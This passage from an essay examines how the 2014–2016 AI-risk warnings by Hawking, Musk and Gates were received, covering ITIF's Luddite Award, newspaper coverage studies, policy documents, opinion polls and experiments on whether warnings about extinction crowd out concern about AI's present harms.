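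Bengio's essay weakens the expertise objection in another way. He wrote that researchers want to think of their work as good, and that it is painful for them to consider that it might be "greatly destructive", so they reach for reassuring arguments. AI researchers know more about AI than Hawking did, but they also have more to lose by deciding that it is dangerous. (The same suspicion applies in reverse to people whose jobs consist of studying the danger.)

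Bengio has become more alarmed since. According to the standfirst of his article *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he describes recent cybersecurity incidents as "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. A week later he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology and needed guardrails like those for nuclear weapons (BNN Bloomberg, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

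Bengio now shares the worry, so nobody can dismiss it on the ground that only outsiders hold it. But treating his change of mind as proof would still be an argument from prestige, even though he is better qualified. LeCun saw the same systems arrive and drew a different conclusion, and Bengio wrote in 2024, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, that the two friends had debated the question many times. Bengio's reasons matter more than his reputation. In 2015 he and others were reassuring largely because the machines were so weak, and that is no longer true.

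### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wants governments to support new technology. It gets about two-thirds of its funding from technology companies, according to NDTV's *Techno-Sceptics' Objection Growing Louder*. Its annual Luddite Award is named after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and goes to whoever has supposedly done most to hold innovation back. The first award, for 2014, went to states that had stopped Tesla from selling its cars directly to buyers, which put ITIF on the side of Musk's company a year before it criticized Musk himself.

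On 30 June 2015 ITIF held a panel titled *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* In its announcement, ITIF described Musk and Gates as luminaries who feared that computers might threaten mankind's existence, and asked whether the sky was really falling. The announcement did not mention Hawking.

On 21 December, ITIF (2015) published ten nominees for the second award and opened an online poll. The first nominee was "alarmists" "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", and ITIF gave Musk and Hawking as examples. Hawking also appeared in the second, for wanting a ban on "killer robots". The other eight included Wyoming, for "effectively outlawing citizen science", and the American paper industry, for opposing electronic labels.

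The press release did not name Gates, but ITIF's longer report on the nominees did, according to both the Guardian article *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (Price, 2015) and the reply that Russell and Tegmark wrote three days later. The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015) repeated the press release's list almost word for word but added Gates to the first entry.

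Most of the press treated the three men as the nominees, although ITIF had nominated "alarmists" in general. IBTimes UK (2015) reported that they had been nominated for "Luddite of the year", and Silicon UK said that ITIF had branded them "innovation killers". Fudzilla's *Gates, Hawking, Musk are Luddites of 2016* (2015) gave the wrong year for the award and reported on 24 December that they had won, although the poll had weeks to run.

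ITIF announced on 19 January 2016 that the alarmists had come first with 27 per cent of the vote. The release again named Musk and Hawking but not Gates. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, took back much of the insult. "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not," he said. He called both men pioneers who had done the public a disservice by demonising AI, and said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research as Musk.

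Headlines still reported that Musk and Hawking had won. In *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, an article for The Independent, Bolton (2016) wrote that neither had been named directly as a nominee, though the December press release had named both. Bolton also linked the award to a separate open letter against autonomous weapons, but ITIF had listed the campaign against those weapons as its own entry, which did not win.

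The vote does not show what the public thought about AI, or even that most voters disliked the warnings. Anyone who came across the poll could take part, so the voters were probably people who followed ITIF or had read about the award. ITIF's announcement did not give the number of voters. The AI alarmists received more votes than any other entry, but 73 per cent of voters picked something else. Famous names may have helped the entry, since few people are likely to have had strong feelings about the subjects of other entries, such as electronic labels.

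Some writers objected to the Luddite Award itself. VentureBeat's *Tech policy group brands Elon Musk a Luddite* blamed it on a technology industry that treated the slightest talk of regulation as an attack on the future. In ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, Lewis Perelman wrote that the honest way to answer a mistaken worry is to point out the mistake, and that the original Luddites had been quite realistic in expecting to lose their jobs to the machines.

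### ITIF's prediction about research money

Besides name-calling, ITIF argued that fear of AI would reduce research funding. Films had already made people afraid of intelligent machines, it said, and famous scientists were now making that fear respectable, so politicians would hesitate to pay for AI research. In a passage that The Kurzweil Library quotes, Atkinson asked what legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race". He warned that continued alarm could "dry up funding" for everything except research on controlling AI. The January release extended the warning to private investment. Bengio had expressed a similar fear in Popular Science, so the concern was not limited to lobbyists.

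ITIF also saw nothing to gain from worrying early. It said that fully autonomous AI was "more like a century than a decade" away and that this "should not be debatable".

On 24 December, Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that scientific questions are debatable by definition, and that AI researchers' own forecasts ranged from never to not very far off. Like Hawking, they wanted safety research to start early. They also noted that Turing and the mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned about superhuman machines. If those two were Luddites along with Gates and Musk, they wrote, "the word has lost its meaning".

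They reversed ITIF's argument about funding. They said that safety research aimed to let AI research continue, and that investors might be more frightened by an accident, such as the sudden stock market plunge known as the "Flash Crash". They also observed that AI had attracted more investment than ever, including the pledges to OpenAI, during the two years when the debate had intensified.

Atkinson (2016) repeated his warning the following June in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths*, writing that there was "a real risk" that policymakers would try to slow AI down, and that people would be lucky if machines became smart enough to make them a sandwich. He was sure humans would stay in control because they would never build such machines unless they were "largely safe", which assumes that the control problem will be solved by the time it matters. Yet he also asked governments to fund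 research on making AI safer and more transparent, which is close to the request in the January 2015 open letter.

Investment in AI continued. In early 2015 Popular Science noted that as many as 170 start-ups were working on AI and that Google had paid $400 million for DeepMind. In February 2026 Fortune reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to double its capital spending to as much as $185 billion. That is more than 400 times the price of DeepMind, but the comparison is rough because capital spending covers buildings and equipment, and not all of it is necessarily for AI.

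Atkinson had predicted a shortage of funding, but private investors put in more money. Some of the early money came from Musk, who helped to fund OpenAI partly because he was afraid of what AI might become. ITIF could still argue that investment would have grown faster without the warnings, and company budgets don't measure government grants, which were Atkinson's first concern.

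## What the grouping did to public opinion and policy

When ITIF warned that alarm would cut off research funding, it assumed that famous men could make the public and politicians afraid of AI. It is hard to say whether they did, partly because people treat three claims as one: that the grouping drew attention to AI risk, that it made people more afraid, and that it made the worry look silly. The first is largely true, at least of the press. The evidence for the second is weak, and almost nobody has tested the third.

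### Attention in the press

In December 2014 the World Economic Forum said that the remarks by Musk and Hawking, along with Bostrom's book, had "the media buzzing". That month, Richard Ingham and Pascale Mollard wrote in a news report, *Artificial intelligence*, that Hawking had brought a "dark, dystopian view" of AI back into the headlines.

The best source of measurements is *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016). Horvitz, who had signed the January 2015 open letter, and Ethan Fast of Stanford searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and marked any specific hopes or fears in it, including the fear of losing control.

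The share of AI articles that raised that fear had more than tripled since the 1980s. "Doomsday" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI articles between 2010 and 2015. One article from 2015 explained what led "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking to worry", already using the two names as shorthand for a point of view.

But the steep rise in AI coverage began in late 2009, five years before Musk spoke at MIT. Fast and Horvitz do not know why, though they mention progress in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers, co-chaired by Horvitz, on the field's long-term future. Their figures are also yearly, which makes it impossible to separate the three men's effect from that of, for example, *Ex Machina*, a 2015 film about a robot that outwits its makers. The data are also thin, because the workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in 30 years,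 and one worker's mark was enough for a paragraph to count.

Fast and Horvitz then trained a program on the newspaper paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. They found a similar rise in talk of losing control of AI, so the trend was not limited to one newspaper.

The grouping did not turn the news against AI in general. Optimistic articles in the New York Times outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. Some later coverage was even more positive. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* classed 78 of 90 mostly British newspaper articles on AI in health as positive and four as negative, though health is a subject that shows AI in a good light. *The guarded engagement loop* describes a large study of headlines about AI worldwide, in which most were neutral and more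 were negative than positive.

### Traces in government documents

In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), the sociologist Vassilis Galanos assembled a chronology of press statements about AI by prestigious people between 2014 and 2018 and traced the statements' impact on policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. Galanos calls these speakers "expanding experts" because they had undoubted expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI. Galanos concludes that AI experts were mostly absent from the debate and recommends that policymakers include them.

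*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis by Galanos (2023), cites two documents from 2017, one from the European Parliament and one from a House of Commons committee, as signs of governments' concern about AI's future. Galanos blames influential non-specialists for a trend of presenting AI either as the solution to many problems or as the end of humanity. The summary of a later talk by Galanos, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, states more directly that prestigious figures such as Hawking and Musk popularised doomsday scenarios and influenced policy discussion from 2014 to 2018.

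If a committee discussed a danger after Hawking had warned of it, and quoted him, then someone there had read him, but this doesn't show what the committee would have written without his warning. By 2017 politicians had other reasons to ask about AI, including Bostrom's book and a DeepMind program's victory over one of the world's best Go players. Musk also didn't need the press to reach politicians, since he warned the US state governors in person. Galanos's evidence is about what well-known individuals said, not about the press habit of naming them together.

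AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* dates the influence on policy to 2023. According to this critical account, US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. Then, in September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the statement on extinction published that May.

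The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Galanos asked whether the warnings influenced policy documents, while AlgorithmWatch asked whether officials counted collapse as a risk, and officials can discuss a fear in a document without endorsing it. The European documents also come from different bodies. Most likely, the early warnings got the subject discussed but had little effect on what officials planned for. Gates had signed the statement that von der Leyen echoed, but so had leading AI researchers, so she had reason to take it seriously even without his signature.

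### What the polls asked, 2014 to 2016

Fortune's *Forget the naysayers* (2015) suggested that fear of robots and computers "may be at an all-time high" since the 1950s, and cited all three men. Polls from the period can't confirm this, because none repeated a question asked just before October 2014.

YouGov's *Young people most worried about A.I. apocalypse* (2014), published 13 days after Hawking's BBC interview, reports the poll most directly connected to any of the three. YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed with his prediction that AI could end humanity. Twenty-seven per cent said it probably would and 50 per cent that it probably would not. Among people under 30, 38 per cent thought it would, compared with 17 per cent of those over 65. The poll gives a fair idea of how many people shared Hawking's worry that month, but it does not show how many he had persuaded, since YouGov had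 no comparison group that answered without hearing his prediction.

One web poll, Tellwut's *Results* (2015), did use Hawking's name and recorded about 1,640 votes. Asked whether people should pay attention to his warnings, "given his exceptional track record in the scientific realm", 53 per cent of voters said yes and 12 per cent said no. The question was leading, and voters on a survey website are not a cross-section of the public. Still, only 41 per cent of those polled believed that developing AI into robots was dangerous, so some must have thought Hawking worth listening to without being convinced.

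In the most useful poll, Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, two months after Gates's AMA. It asked how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", without naming any of the three men. Sixteen per cent were very worried and 28 per cent somewhat worried, while 55 per cent were not too worried or not worried at all.

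Monmouth also asked how much people had read or heard about recent developments in AI. Only 12 per cent had heard a lot, and 35 per cent had heard nothing. Of those who had heard a lot, 44 per cent were worried, compared with 47 per cent of those who had heard nothing. If the coverage was frightening people, those who had followed the news should have been more worried. The worry among those who had heard nothing can hardly have come from headlines about Gates joining Musk and Hawking.

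This evidence is only suggestive. About 120 people in the sample had heard a lot, too few for a precise figure. College graduates were also more likely to have followed AI news and much less likely to be worried, which could have hidden a real effect of the coverage.

Monmouth also repeated a question from 1987. The share of Americans who said AI would do more harm than good had barely changed, from 39 per cent in 1987 to 42 per cent in 2015. The share who expected more good than harm had fallen from 20 per cent to 11, and more people now expected equal amounts of each.

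In Britain, YouGov surveyed more than 2,000 people for the British Science Association in early 2016. Thirty-six per cent believed that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, and 60 per cent believed that it would mean fewer jobs within ten years. Business Insider used the first figure in its headline, *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016). Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported the same survey in a quite relaxed tone.

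That same year YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 5 per cent chose robots or AI, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). So about a third of Britons agreed that AI was a threat when a pollster raised the idea, but few chose it from a list of dangers. A writer could therefore have cited a reputable poll from 2016 to show either that the public was terrified of AI or that it was unconcerned.

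Americans' answers also depended on the question. CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016), a telephone survey of 1,021 adults in February, found that 30 per cent thought AI a greater threat to humanity than human intelligence, while about two-thirds thought the reverse. Fifteen per cent called the quest to advance AI dangerous, and 53 per cent called it important. Hawking appeared in a joke question about where to shelter from a robot army, and 3 per cent chose his house, far fewer than chose the nearest military base.

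### Why the later rise proves little

In January 2023 Monmouth put its questions to 805 Americans. Monmouth University (2023) gives both sets of answers:

| | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten human existence | 44% | 55% |
| Very worried | 16% | 25% |
| AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
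| Thinking machines would hurt quality of life | 54% | 56% |
| Had heard a lot about recent developments | 12% | 35% |

The margins of error were 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 in 2023, so the 11-point rise in worry about human existence is unlikely to be chance. One could make a decent case from this table that the grouping changed public opinion, because the only fear that clearly grew was of extinction, the danger associated with the three men.

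But two polls eight years apart cannot show when the change happened. ChatGPT came out two months before the second one, and 60 per cent of respondents had already heard of it. The British extinction question helps date the change because YouGov kept asking it. The share who chose AI rose suddenly in 2023, after six years of tracking, and YouGov connected the jump with ChatGPT and the extinction statement. The series began too late to catch any rise in 2014 or 2015, but only 5 per cent of Britons chose AI in its first year, 2016, so the earlier coverage cannot have added more than a few points.

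It is also unclear which people, if any, the warnings frightened. In YouGov's 2014 poll, young Americans were the most likely to expect AI to end humanity. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, they were the least worried, with 46 per cent of those under 35 expressing worry compared with 61 per cent of those aged 55 and over. The polls asked different questions, so attitudes may not have reversed, but the pattern does not look like a single fear spreading from the 2015 headlines.

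Many people expected powerful AI soon in any case. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans in which the median respondent put the chance of such AI by 2028 at 54 per cent. That was considerably sooner than experts had predicted in earlier surveys.

By 2026 people could judge AI for themselves. In a national poll that Quinnipiac University (2026) published in March, 51 per cent of Americans said they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about. A slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and more were concerned than excited. In its summary, the university linked the concern to AI's use at work, in politics and in the military, and to data centres.

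None of this can be attributed to the 2015 coverage. Between the early polls and the recent ones, companies released far more capable systems, and Bengio and other leading researchers began to issue their own warnings. No pollster seems to have run the kind of survey needed to isolate the grouping's effect, which would have to start before Musk's remark at MIT, repeat one question every few months, and distinguish people who had seen the coverage from people who had not.

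### Experiments on warnings

An experiment could test whether the name attached to a warning about AI affects how seriously people take it, which the polls cannot do. Researchers could give the same warning to several random groups, attribute it to Hawking, Musk, Gates, an AI researcher or nobody, depending on the group, and compare the responses. No experiment of this kind on the three men appears to have been published.

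The claim that the grouping made the worry look unserious rests mostly on anecdotes, such as the Luddite Award and the joke about Hawking's house. Ingham and Mollard opened their report on Hawking's warning with HAL 9000, the robots of *I, Robot* and the Terminator, which probably made the warning seem less serious. But The Economist thought the three names were a reason to take an old fear more seriously. The grouping may have had both effects, on different readers.

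Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in the UK, mostly between 2017 and 2019, and they complained that hype might harm their research by making people hope for or fear more than the researchers could deliver. Many also admitted that they exaggerated a little to get funding. The interviews show that researchers found the public excitement awkward, but not that the public had stopped taking AI risk seriously.

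Researchers have tested a related accusation, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. AlgorithmWatch makes this accusation against Musk in particular. It compares his AI warnings to his promotion of the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, which it says he promoted to stop a high-speed railway in California. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK saw different portrayals of AI's risks. People who had seen dramatic warnings were still highly concerned about present problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

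Hoes announced the result on social media, saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objected to the phrase but noted that any bias she had would have been against her own conclusion. That makes the finding more believable.

The experiments suggest that the 2015 headlines did not make readers care less about their jobs. But a warning in an online survey is much less exposure than years of news stories. The experiments also did not test what editors choose to print, and in 2015 editors mostly left out Gates's worry about jobs.

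By focusing on extinction, the press may have dropped the part of the warnings that would have moved more people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. It argues that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. It says concern rises when the message is about something closer to home, such as work, relationships or mental health. The study is about mobilising the public, but a reaction to a message doesn't show that someone would join a campaign. Still, the early polls fit its argument. In April 2015 far more Americans told Monmouth pollsters that thinking machines would hurt jobs than said they were worried about extinction.
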